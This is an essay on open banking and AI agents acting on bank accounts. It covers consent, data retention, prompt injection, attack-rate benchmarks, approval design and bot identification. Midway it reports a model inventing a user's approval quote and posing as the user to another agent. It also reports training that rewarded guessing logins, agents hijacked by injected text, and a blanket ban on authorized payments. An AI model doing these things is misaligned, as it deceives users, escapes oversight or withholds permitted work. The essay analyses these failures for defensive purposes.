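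The case produced the best evidence on whether the screens misled people. PNC's expert showed participants a short video of Venmo from 2019, followed by the screens for linking an account. Of those who saw the PNC-branded login screen, 79 percent thought PNC had provided or approved it, or had a business connection with the company that provided it. In a second group, which saw a version with only Plaid's branding and a disclaimer, 38 percent made the same mistake (Tushnet 2024, *Court accepts survey with disclaimer control that causes 38% confusion*). That version resembled the screen Plaid was using by 2024. Clearer labeling therefore cut the confusion by about half but did not eliminate it.

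Plaid's experts replied that the confusion made little difference. Plaid's internal tests suggested that 95 to 99 percent of the PNC customers who linked their accounts would have done so without PNC's branding. Plaid had also written that logos and colors had "a significant impact on conversion", the share of people who finish linking. Both statements can be true, because a few more customers in every hundred matter to a company that earned up to a dollar per link.

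One of the experts argued that people who reach the login screen have already chosen the app and decided to connect a bank. That is probably right, and it makes better consent screens less likely to protect customers. Most people who want Venmo to work will give their bank password to whoever asks for it, so limits on what the recipient may do with the data matter more.

PNC and Plaid settled in September 2024 on confidential terms, according to Banking Dive. At the same time, PNC (2024) announced that its customers could connect to apps through Plaid without giving Plaid their logins. Akoya, in which PNC has invested, runs the connection, so PNC's investment gained from the deal. TD had signed a similar agreement with Plaid in December 2023. Because customers of both banks no longer have to type their passwords into Plaid's screen, the banks don't need to argue about its design.

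### Yodlee and the sale of transaction data

An aggregator can also use the data for a second business the customer doesn't know about. In August 2020 Deborah Wesch sued Yodlee and its parent company, Envestnet. Her *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Wesch, 2020) described aggregators as companies that repackage data for sale to advertisers, investors and researchers. She and the plaintiffs who joined her objected to what Yodlee did with data from people who linked their bank accounts through a service called Instant Account Verification.

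Yodlee and Envestnet responded that users had consented and that the plaintiffs had not alleged tangible injury from the sale of anonymized data, according to Law360's *Clark v. Yodlee, Inc. et al*. Removing the name from a bank history gives limited protection, because the history may still show the person's employer, landlord and usual grocery store, which together can identify them.

The judge let the main claims go ahead in February 2021. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Lowey Dannenberg, she recognized that people reasonably expect their financial data to stay private. But in September 2024 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all Yodlee's users, according to *California Federal Court Denies Class Certification in Data Privacy Case* (2024), a post by Yodlee's law firm on the blog Inside Class Actions.

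In January 2025 she ruled for Yodlee on most of the remaining claims. Two of the five plaintiffs had used the service only after they sued. For the other three, she found no evidence that Yodlee had collected their bank transactions, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Grants Summary Judgment on Most Claims in Data Privacy Case* (2025) reported. Only California privacy claims over Yodlee's indefinite storage of bank information could proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows only California privacy claims to proceed* (2025).

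So the case did not settle whether an aggregator may sell transaction data on the basis of a privacy policy. It did show how hard it is for customers to enforce a limit on use. The plaintiffs complained about their transaction data, but they had apparently used a product that didn't collect it. Customers see only the app, and can't easily find out which of an aggregator's products handled their account or where the data went afterward. A bank or regulator that can inspect the aggregator is in a much better position to check.

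### Rules for an app with one purpose

The screen that collects a login should name the company that will receive it and not imitate the bank. Many people will still misunderstand, so the developer should choose defaults that protect customers who don't read the screen. A payment app that has to confirm who owns an account needs only a name and an account number, so an aggregator should not fetch 3,700 transactions for it.

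Access should end on a fixed date unless the customer renews it, as under the one-year limit in the CFPB's 2024 rule. It should also end when the customer deletes the app, because more than a third of app users assume that closing or deleting an app ends its access.

Deleting an app from a phone does not send Plaid the command that ends the app's link, though the settlement obliged Plaid to keep telling apps about this command. The developer could instead end the link after, say, three months in which the customer has not opened the app. Plaid may still keep the data if another of the customer's apps uses it, which is reasonable if the customer knows about the other app.

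### Purposes that change with each request

These rules assume that an app's purpose stays the same. In an example from FDX, a customer lets an AI assistant read checking-account transactions for budgeting, and later asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides it needs the full account history, which the customer never agreed to share. A traditional app would have to register the new purpose and ask for consent again.

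The easy option is to request access to everything on the first day, as some apps with several functions already do. Customers then learn almost nothing from the consent screen, and the operator holds years of their records in case they ask about insurance.

An agent has one advantage over a budgeting app because the customer has just stated the purpose in their own words, which is better evidence of what they want than a click on Continue. The customer may not know which data the task requires, but the agent can tell them. For example, it might say that it needs a year of insurance payments from the checking account and will delete them once it has answered. If the operator keeps that message and a log of what the agent read, someone can later check whether the agent read only what it said it would.

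An agent that asked for consent on every page would annoy people, and they would soon approve its requests without reading them. FDX calls this consent fatigue. A sensible compromise is to treat the customer's request as permission to read what the task plainly needs on the site they named. The agent should ask again before it opens a different account, sends data to another company or continues after the task is finished, and it should get separate confirmation for payments.

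Limits on data are harder to apply when an agent works from screenshots than when it requests data with an access token. An agent looking for one insurance payment on a bank's website also sees the customer's salary, rent and pharmacy purchases. The operator can't prevent that, but it can delete the screenshots when the task ends and keep only the answer.

FDX warns that agents may go back to logging in with passwords if the categories attached to tokens are too rigid for changing tasks. A bank that allows too little access through its token connection could therefore end up exposing more data.

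Naming the recipient is also more complicated, because several companies may handle the data. A fintech company's agent might fetch transactions through the bank's API and send them to another company's model to sort into categories. The model's supplier then holds bank data without being a party to the agreement between the bank and the fintech company. The agent could instead send only a merchant code and ask what kind of shop it belongs to, so the supplier wouldn't see whose purchase it was. An agent that works from screenshots can't limit the data this way unless the model runs on the customer's own machine. When the supplier does receive customer data, the consent screen should name the supplier as well as the product. This helps even customers who recognize neither name, because a regulator or journalist can look them up.

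### When the assistant gives the consent

The FDX brief shows what can go wrong over a longer period with its example of an assistant that keeps a budgeting app connected. The assistant renews the permission after twelve months, and six months later it adds the customer's investment accounts because this seems to fit the customer's goals. Three years after the original instruction, nobody has consulted the customer again.

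An expiry date on consent protects people by making them decide again. Any such limit, including the CFPB's one-year limit, would have no effect if software clicked the renewal button for them.

Renewing access is easier to defend than adding the investment accounts. "Keep it connected" covers renewing the same access, and a customer who gave that instruction might be annoyed to find the app disconnected. It doesn't cover new accounts, and an assistant should ask customers about their financial goals rather than guess. An assistant should therefore be free to renew access on the same terms for a limited period, provided it tells the customer each time, but only the customer should be able to widen that access.

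The case for this is stronger if the budgeting app's developer also runs the assistant, which FDX considers possible, because the company would then be answering its own request for more data.

Telling the model not to approve such requests is a weak safeguard, because the model may misread the screen or the instruction. The operator can instead program the surrounding software to stop at consent screens and hand control to the customer. The bank can help by requiring a fingerprint or passkey for new accounts, since the assistant may be able to read a texted code. FDX lists extra checks for high-risk actions and time limits on delegation as ideas under discussion, but has not adopted a standard for either.

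### Memory and training

An app that loses its token still has the data it collected earlier, and customers often want it to keep that data. For example, someone who disconnects a bank from a payment app probably expects the app to keep the account number.

With an agent, it is harder to tell what data the operator has kept. In another FDX example, an agent reads six months of transactions into its memory, a store of passages and summaries that it searches when the customer asks a question. After the customer revokes access, the bank sends nothing more, but the agent can still describe the customer's spending. Akoya sees "no clean technical solution" for information that an agent has already summarized or built into its reasoning.

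If the operator of an AI agent labels each passage in the agent's memory with the account it came from, it can find and delete those passages when the customer disconnects that account. It can also discard a summary that combines several accounts and produce a new one from the remaining accounts. This takes extra work, and an operator who didn't label the passages from the start will have trouble doing it later.

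When an agent uses the customer's password, there is no token whose cancellation could trigger deletion of the data. Plaid's settlement used a failed login as the trigger, which works for software that logs in every night. An agent that logged in once to answer a question would never detect that the password had changed. A fixed expiry date is better for such agents, and the memory of a single task should be deleted when the task ends unless the customer asks the agent to remember it.

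Data use is harder to limit when a company trains a model on customers' bank records. The company can delete its copy of the records afterward, but it has no reliable way to remove one person's contribution from the model without retraining it. The FDX brief leaves model training out of its scope.

The Yodlee dispute is the closest precedent for training AI on customers' bank data, which also uses data from one service in another product. An AI company could defend itself as Yodlee did, by arguing that its terms allowed the use and that it had removed the names. Customers would find it even harder to prove that their own records had gone into the product. The company should therefore train on bank data only if the customer separately agrees to it, and customers who refuse should get the same service. Accepting a chatbot's general terms, perhaps a year before connecting a bank, is not good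 evidence that a customer consented to this training.

### What Plaid requires of AI companies

Banks and aggregators can use contracts to impose limits that customers could not negotiate themselves. Plaid now connects customers' accounts to hundreds of AI apps and services, including those of OpenAI and Perplexity. In *Consumer Choice, Consumer Protection, and the Future of Finance*, Plaid's head of legal affairs, Jelena McWilliams (2026), says that all of them agreed to the data protection standards that banks require of everyone else.

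It is a good sign that the AI companies got no exemption from the standards. But banks developed those standards mainly for apps with a fixed purpose, and McWilliams's post does not list them. A customer can't tell from the post whether OpenAI may train on their transactions, how long an assistant may remember the transactions, or what happens to that memory when the customer disconnects the bank. Plaid could answer these questions by publishing the relevant clauses.

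The contracts also cover only data that passes through Plaid. If a customer gives an agent their bank password instead, neither Plaid nor the bank has an agreement with the operator about that data. The customer can rely only on the operator's own terms, which most people won't have read.

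## Preventing mistaken and hijacked actions

Consent screens and contracts limit what a company may do with a customer's data, but they don't stop software from pressing the wrong button. Agent operators can learn little from aggregators about preventing such mistakes, because most aggregator scripts only read data. A redesigned page usually stopped the script, and even copying a figure into the wrong field didn't move any money.

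An agent that pays bills can make a mistake and keep going. Suppose it clicks the payment button on the power company's website and the page takes ten seconds to respond. The next screenshot still shows the button, so the model clicks it again. The customer has now paid twice, and the agent reports success.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent that ordered groceries and booked tables in a browser under the user's oversight. OpenAI listed model mistakes and prompt injections as separate risks. Prompt injections need different precautions from mistakes because an attacker will keep trying until something works.

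### Mistakes without an attacker

Benchmarks such as OSWorld test agents on open-ended tasks in real computer environments. A completion rate is a poor measure of the risk an agent poses to a bank account, because an agent that gives up at the login page and one that pays the wrong company both count as failures.

In OpenAI's internal safety evaluation of computer use, the rate of unintended actions fell from 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to the developer site Tenten. Adding an automatic review lowered the rates to 4.3 percent for Sol and 1.8 percent for Astra. The evaluation probably concentrates on situations where an agent is likely to overstep, so these rates are not the chance of a mistake in an ordinary task such as ordering groceries.

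Training can also teach an agent to misbehave. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some training environments for Claude Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related cheating then appeared in environments outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments, but only from later training runs. On a real website, an agent that guesses passwords could lock the customer out, and the site would have good reason to treat it as an attacker.

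Ordinary programming can prevent the double payment. The program that carries out the agent's clicks can record that it has pressed a payment button, then refuse to press it again until the agent has checked the payment history. Aggregators rarely needed this precaution, since reading a balance twice does no harm.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare three kettles in an online shop, and a review of one kettle includes a sentence asking AI systems to end their answer with a joke about penguins.

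When the agent opens the page, its program sends the text or a screenshot to the model, so the customer's request and the stranger's sentence are in the same input. The developer can label the page as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions found there, but which text the model follows still depends on how it interprets the wording and context. If it follows the stranger's sentence, the customer gets a penguin joke along with the kettle recommendation. An aggregator's script that copied the same review would have stored the sentence as text without acting on it.

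A real attacker would ask for something more harmful than a joke, and the agent might do it through the customer's own login, so the attacker never needs the password. OpenAI compares the method to phishing that targets the agent in the browser instead of the person using it. Attackers don't have to choose a victim either, since Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarizes them.

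Prompt injections can reach the agent through emails, PDFs, images and database records as well as web pages, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Even a bank's own pages contain text that strangers wrote, such as the reference on an incoming payment. A token-based connection would deliver that reference too, so a dedicated interface does not remove the risk of prompt injection.

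Site operators themselves may also try to influence the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines injections by service providers and cites research on attacks that change what an AI system recommends. A shop that steered agents toward its most expensive kettle would be somewhere between advertising and hijacking, and the customer would probably never find out.

### What the tests found

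Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, come from several tests. Fable 5.2 has since followed it.

Gray Swan, a security company, built one benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It ran public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and used them in 37 scenarios. The attacks tried to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or make an unintended payment.

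Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves by practicing on the test scenarios. Anthropic ran its own browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, using attacks selected for their effectiveness against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, computer-use scenarios | Up to 15 | 4.1% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
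| Shade, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | None |
| Stronger version of Shade, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |

Computer use has quickly become much safer. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those last two rates correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios in September, the number the attacker broke fell from 11 to 2.

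The coding results are a reason not to rely on a zero attack success rate. In the February tests, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. In September, the older version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26 percent of coding attempts, and the stronger version succeeded in 56.87 percent on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers that attacker unrealistically powerful because it practices on the test itself and gets 200 tries. Anthropic reported the stronger version's results only for coding, so its effect on browser agents is unknown.

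The browser test also used a limited sample. Even if every attempt was independent, zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27 percent. The attempts weren't independent, because each scenario was tried ten times. If we count scenarios instead, the limit is about 2.7 percent.

A scenario can also involve more than one model, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber and biology content pass some requests to an older Claude model. In the browser test without injection safeguards, this happened in about 16 percent of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By this count, attacks succeeded in about 12 percent of those attempts and under 1 percent of the others. Anthropic checked the successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, switching models made no real difference.

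Attacks on other companies' agents succeeded more often on that benchmark. After 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 percent of cases across all scenarios. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan conducted the tests.

These scores change with the set of attacks. In July, The Decoder reported 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In September, the same model scored 4.8 percent, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Scores also depend on how a benchmark defines success. Some benchmarks, such as WASP, distinguish agents that start to follow the attacker's instructions from those that complete the attacker's task.

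OpenAI reports similar progress. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, as they do for a browser agent. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has also called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved" (quoted in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, 2026). Agent operators should therefore plan for attacks that get through.

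### Attacks on real websites

Attackers are already trying injections on live web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 32,187 that appeared between September 2025 and September 2026. It pairs each one with a copy of the page without the injection, so developers can test whether a detector reacts to the attack or to the rest of the page.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines how common such attacks are, which techniques they use and what they aim for. It cites a report of a weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and one by the security company Palo Alto Networks on attacks it observed on websites.

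We cannot tell from a count of injections how many agents obeyed them or whether anyone lost money. As with stolen passwords, the absence of well-known losses is weak evidence that nobody has lost money. A customer who finds a strange order may blame a thief, a shop or their own forgetfulness before suspecting that text on a page they never read misled their agent.

### A year of daily use

A small chance of failure becomes a large one with repetition. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year of one session a day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^365. The rates below are illustrative.

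| Harmful failures per session | Chance of at least one in a year | Failures per day among a million daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 10 |

Hijacking also requires the customer to encounter an attack. Suppose one session in a hundred includes a hostile page. If attacks succeed at the 2.64 percent rate from the browser test, the customer has about a 9 percent chance of a hijacking within a year. At 0.27 percent, the upper limit for the protected agent if attempts were independent, the chance is about 1 percent. That would still be about 10,000 of every million customers.

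One hostile page in a hundred sessions is a guess, and it matters as much as the attack rate. An agent that only visits the power company will meet far fewer hostile pages than one that reads email and shops. Failures may also come in clusters that a yearly average would hide, because an attacker who finds a working method can use it on many customers in one day.

People also pay bills twice and fall for fake pages, so the relevant comparison is between the agent and the same customer doing the errands by hand. For electricity bills, an agent that fails once in 100,000 sessions would probably be safer, but most people would do better to pay the bills themselves if it fails once in 1,000.

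### Keeping reading apart from acting

The most useful practice to take from fintech is giving software permission to read account data but not to act on the account. A bank can attach this limit to an access token. If a prompt injection then causes the agent to request a payment, the bank will refuse it.

FDX calls the line between reading data and starting an action the "actuation boundary". It observes that although a model's decisions vary, the requests it sends to an API remain structured and predictable. The bank can therefore allow a request for transaction data and reject a request for a transfer without understanding the model's reasoning.

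A password doesn't separate viewing an account from making payments, because the customer's login can do everything. The operator has to build a read-only mode into its own software. This is hard because when the model selects a point on the screen to click, the software has to determine whether the button there shows last month's bill or pays it. The software can look up the button in the page's code or have a second model check the click, but websites label their buttons in many ways. A bank could help by offering customers a second login that can only view the account.

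Reading can also cause harm. Thieves have used transaction data to link victims' accounts to payment services, and a hijacked agent could pass a customer's salary or address to a stranger by typing it into a form on another site. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. So a read-only mode should also restrict where the agent can send data. An agent that reads a bank statement shouldn't be able to open arbitrary websites in the same session, and an agent doesn't need to be logged in to the bank while it compares insurance offers on the open web.

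These limits make agents somewhat less convenient. A customer who asks an agent to find a cheaper insurer and switch to it is asking it to read, browse and act in one task. The operator can split the task into three sessions with different permissions and pass only the necessary facts between them, such as the current premium. A hostile page could still influence what the browsing session passes on, so the customer should check the result before the last step.

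### Asking before a payment

An agent can stop and ask the customer before it spends money or changes a setting, but this only helps if the customer reads the question. FDX warned of consent fatigue but gave no figures. In the PNC survey, many participants misread a login screen with a disclaimer, and they saw it only once. Someone who sees twenty approval requests a day will probably pay less attention to each.

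Customers also can't be the main defense against prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the programmer Simon Willison argues that ordinary users can't be expected to spot these attacks.

Customers are more likely to notice something odd if the agent asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 300 payments a year, and 288 of them go to companies the customer has paid before, for about the usual amount. If it asks only about the other 12, the customer has roughly one decision a month to make. The agent should always ask about a new recipient, an unusually large amount, or a change to the email address, phone number or password.

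The approval request should come from the program around the model. A hijacked model could describe a payment to a stranger as an electricity bill, so the program should take the recipient and the amount from the payment page. Tenten recommends that an approval request show the target, the scope and the expected change. At FDX's July webinar, Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove wanted a clear moment when open-ended browsing or chatting becomes a deliberate, authorized action. A customer who wrote "sort out my bills" an hour ago hasn't approved a particular payment.

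The user's answer should also go straight to the program. Anthropic found that in one case during internal use, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user granting it. In another case, it started a second agent and wrote instructions to it as if it were the user, but a safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic saw such workarounds in less than 0.01 percent of the activity it monitored. A program that accepts approval only through a button the model can't press would prevent both cases.

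Some products now ask a second AI system to check actions instead of asking the customer. In Anthropic's auto mode, one check inspects incoming material for injections, and another blocks actions that look dangerous. Together they cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser test from 29 to none. In the Shade computer-use test, two attacks succeeded without the check on incoming material, and two succeeded with that check alone. Automatic checks don't get tired, so they suit the many small steps between approvals. The customer should still approve payments to someone new, because only the customer knows whether they owe that person money.

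### Blocked sites and spending limits

An operator can also keep an agent away from some sites. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, OpenAI lets businesses control which websites and desktop programs GPT-6 Astra may use, whether it may upload or download files, and when a person must confirm an action. A list of permitted sites is stricter than a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can easily create a new site that isn't on the forbidden list. But it only reduces the risk, since a permitted shop still publishes reviews by strangers, and a review could contain instructions meant to hijack the agent.

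Anthropic appears to forbid some actions entirely. In November a hacker published what were said to be the complete instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They tell the model to refuse to trade stocks, transfer money or type real passwords, even if the user authorizes it, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). This ban blocks hijackers, but also customers who want to pay their rent. It also relies on the model following its instructions, which prompt injection tries to prevent. The operator can enforce the same ban more reliably in the program that carries out the clicks.

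A spending limit works even when every other safeguard has failed, provided that the bank or card company enforces it and the agent can't change it. For example, if the agent's card works only at the power company, a hijacker can at most use it to prepay the customer's electricity.

Spending limits give less protection for general shopping. An agent that may spend $50 a day could lose $18,250 over a year if nobody checked the statements, so the account also needs a monthly cap and a message to the customer after each purchase. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from changing the delivery address or the phone number that receives sign-in codes. Few errands require these changes, so the operator can block those pages by default.

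## Identifying the software and deciding whether to admit it

An operator can limit what its agent does, but the website receives only a login. The customer, a budgeting app's script, an AI agent paying a bill and a thief can all enter the right password, and the site has to determine within seconds which of them to admit.

In an example from FDX, a bank notices a jump in sessions that log in, open the transaction history and export it. Some come from AI assistants that customers have authorized, others from unauthorized scrapers. Most bot detectors look for automation, so they can't tell the two groups apart.

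Suppose a bank gets one million logins a day, including 10,000 from customers' agents and 100 from thieves' software. Its detector catches 90 percent of automated sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. Blocking every flagged session would stop about 9,900 people, 9,000 customers' agents and 90 of the thieves' logins. Whenever thieves are rare, blocking automation mainly stops customers. Asking flagged visitors for a one-time code is gentler than turning them away, though an agent that can read the customer's texts may pass that check.

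### How banks recognized aggregators

Aggregators were easy to spot in bulk because their scripts behaved as few customers do. They signed in to thousands of accounts from a small range of network addresses, often at night, and opened the same pages in the same order.

When a bank cooperated with an aggregator, the aggregator gave the bank its network addresses, and the bank kept a list of them to identify the aggregator's logins. It could then slow those logins at busy times, block them all at once or, as with Yodlee, stop asking for a one-time code. But an address shows only whose computers sent the login. When thieves typed stolen passwords into budgeting apps, those logins came from approved addresses too.

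An aggregator could try to avoid recognition by spreading its logins over many addresses and copying the details that an ordinary browser sends. Plaid disguised its traffic in its early years. A bank executive said in American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* that newer aggregators do the same.

An AI agent on the customer's laptop looks ordinary without any disguise because it uses a real browser and the customer's home IP address, so a website has to identify it by its behavior. An agent that works from screenshots pauses while the model processes each one, clicks a precise point and then enters a whole username in one burst. But customers can show similar patterns, since password managers also fill in logins instantly and blind customers who use screen readers often move through a page by keyboard. An operator could also add random delays to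 its agent's clicks to make them look more human.

### The European certificate

Since September 2019, European Union law has required any company that reads customers' bank accounts or starts payments for them to identify itself with a certificate when it connects to the bank.

The company obtains a license from its national regulator, then buys the certificate from an approved issuer, which confirms the license. The certificate contains the company's name, its license number, the regulator's name and the services the company may offer, such as reading accounts. The bank's server checks all this before it returns any data. The company signs individual messages with a second type of certificate, so the bank can later prove who sent a request. If the bank's API fails and the company falls back on the pages built for customers, it must still identify itself.

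A certificate does not show that the customer agreed to anything, so the bank still has to check the customer's login. It can remain valid after the company loses its license, so a careful bank also looks the company up in the regulator's register. Someone who builds an agent at home cannot get a certificate.

Companies had a good reason to present the certificate, because EU law let a bank refuse a licensed company only for objective reasons, such as suspected fraud. The United States had no such arrangement, and banks and aggregators there settled access by blocking and bargaining.

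### Four disputes between 2015 and 2025

In the fall of 2015, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo interrupted or slowed aggregators' access. Mint users saw error messages or old balances. The banks cited security and the strain that mass logins put on their servers. In an April 2016 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, added that outside companies took more data than they needed and kept using it for years. Access returned, and in January 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data to Mint's owner, Intuit, through tokens.

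In November 2018, apps that relied on Plaid similarly lost access to Capital One customers' accounts. Capital One attributed this to tighter security. It had already built an API that it wanted outside companies to use. The connection later returned, and Plaid now links Capital One accounts through the bank's own login page.

In 2019 a security upgrade at PNC stopped many of its customers from linking their accounts to Venmo through Plaid. PNC objected that aggregators stored account numbers indefinitely, often without customers' knowledge. Customers could still link their accounts by typing in their account number and waiting for small test deposits. PNC also suggested Zelle, a competing payment service that it part-owns. PNC and Plaid did not agree on a token connection until September 2024, after nearly four years in court.

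The latest dispute involves Trustly, a Swedish company that lets people pay directly from their bank accounts and whose clients include Coinbase and Western Union. Security teams at Wells Fargo and PNC saw it scraping aggressively. In October 2025, Wells Fargo sent two letters demanding that Trustly stop scraping and stop using the bank's logo. Both banks told Trustly to get the data through Akoya's API instead. The dispute became public in November. Five months later, Trustly had dropped the logo but was still scraping Wells Fargo customers' data, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

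It is unclear why Trustly kept scraping. It had called scraping a "risky practice" in a letter to the CFPB, and people familiar with the matter told American Banker that it had an API and a relationship with Akoya. It may have kept scraping because a scraper can copy anything on the customer's pages, including data the API leaves out.

### Security, server load and competition

Banks' complaint that scraping overloads their servers is plausible but does not justify blocking aggregators. The CFPB's figures for 2022 imply roughly 500 access attempts per consumer. Across the industry, all attempts would average about 1,600 per second over the year. The largest banks would receive a big share, and more at the hours when apps update. But a bank can solve this by giving each aggregator a quota or a time slot.

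JPMorgan found that only 13 percent of the data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Most of the traffic therefore runs in the background, but it can still serve customers, since someone who installs a budgeting app wants it to update overnight. The figure is more relevant to who should pay for the servers than to which software to admit.

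AI agents could increase the load. In FDX's example, an agent with permission to read a checking account requests the full history every five minutes instead of once a day. Each request is permitted, but 288 of them a day resemble data harvesting. A bank that can identify the agent can slow it down without affecting anyone else.

The security complaint was stronger, because stored passwords and waived codes were dangerous and a bank that saw unexplained automated logins had reason to stop them. But the banks also gained commercially from some of the blocks, and in April 2026 fintech trade groups accused the largest banks of wanting to "crush competition", according to American Banker.

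What a bank offered in place of the access it removed is useful for judging its decision. In 2015 most aggregators had no alternative, so the blocks hurt customers. In 2019 PNC recommended its own payment service, which made its security argument look weaker than it was. Trustly has the weakest case of the blocked companies because it could have used an API, although PNC has invested in the company that runs that API. Token connections are a much more realistic substitute now than in 2015. According to FDX (2026), more than 114 million customer accounts use APIs that follow its standards.

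### Sofort and the German banks' terms

Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, had to judge the same mix of motives in a case about Sofort, a payment service for online shoppers. At checkout, the shopper entered their online-banking PIN and a one-time transaction code on Sofort's page. Sofort's software logged in to the bank, checked that the account held enough money, submitted the transfer and notified the shop that payment was on its way. Some German banks also backed a competing service, giropay.

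Standard terms drafted by the German banking industry's joint committee barred customers from entering their PINs and codes on the sites of services like Sofort. A customer who paid that way was breaking the contract with their own bank, so the banks did not need to detect Sofort's software.

The office ruled in mid-2016 that these terms violated German and European competition law. The banks defended the terms as a security measure, but the office found that they were not a necessary part of a consistent security concept and that they kept non-bank payment services out of online shopping. German courts later upheld the decision.

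The ruling is a limited guide to AI agents for two reasons. The banks had written the terms together, which competition law treats more severely than one bank's decision about its own website. Banks also have a better security argument now than in 2016, because text on a web page can hijack an AI agent, while Sofort's script did one predictable thing.

Even so, US banks are rapidly rewriting their terms of service in response to agents, as Mills reported. A clause that forbids every outside agent has the same weakness as the German terms, because it treats a read-only assistant from a known company the same as an unknown program that can move money. A bank that cares about security should be able to say which safeguards would lead it to admit an agent.

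### Why software stays unnoticed

Software that identifies itself is easy to block, so its operator often does better if it goes unnoticed. Suppose an operator's agent attempts 1,000 errands. Sites detect and stop 200 of them if the agent poses as a person, but if it identifies itself, half the sites refuse it and 500 errands fail. The operator that identifies its agent completes 300 fewer errands, and its customers may move to an agent that finishes more of them.

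In this example, operators would have no reason to hide their agents if sites refused fewer than one in five agents that identified themselves. Better detection would also discourage hiding by making it fail more often, but it would mistake more people for agents. Lawsuits make hiding more expensive for a large company but have almost no effect on a customer who built the agent at home.

Software can benefit from identifying itself. Waiving the codes made Yodlee's links more reliable than those of a competitor that disguised itself, but it also helped thieves. A site could offer safer benefits to agents that identify themselves, such as fewer CAPTCHAs, pages that change less often, or a higher limit on visits.

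Amazon's dispute with Meta shows how this works for agents. Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times in five days. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. On September 20, Amazon told users that it had blocked Muse.

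Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself when it made purchases. Amazon's terms require agents to include a short text label in their web requests, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). Amazon also objected that Muse could view customers' account pages and purchase history, and that it appeared to capture and store their credentials. Meta says a second AI system, Sentinel, keeps Muse from directly accessing passwords and card numbers. Both companies may be right, since a password can be stored on Meta's servers without the model reading it.

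Amazon has a legitimate complaint about disclosure. But it also competes with Meta for shoppers and has its own AI shopping assistants, and an agent that compares prices elsewhere threatens its sales. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025 so that sites could recognize them. If Amazon blocks that agent anyway, other operators will conclude that signing mainly makes an agent easier to block.

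### What a signed request proves

The text label in Amazon's terms is weak evidence, because any program can copy it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, developed Web Bot Auth, a method that replaces the label with a signature.

The agent operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other on its own website. Each time the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign the site's address and the time. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor using the agent's name can't produce a valid signature, and a copied signature soon expires.

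Visa and Cloudflare used this method to build the Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping agents. Visa vets the agents' operators and lists their keys. The signed request shows the shop whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can add details that help the shop recognize a returning customer.

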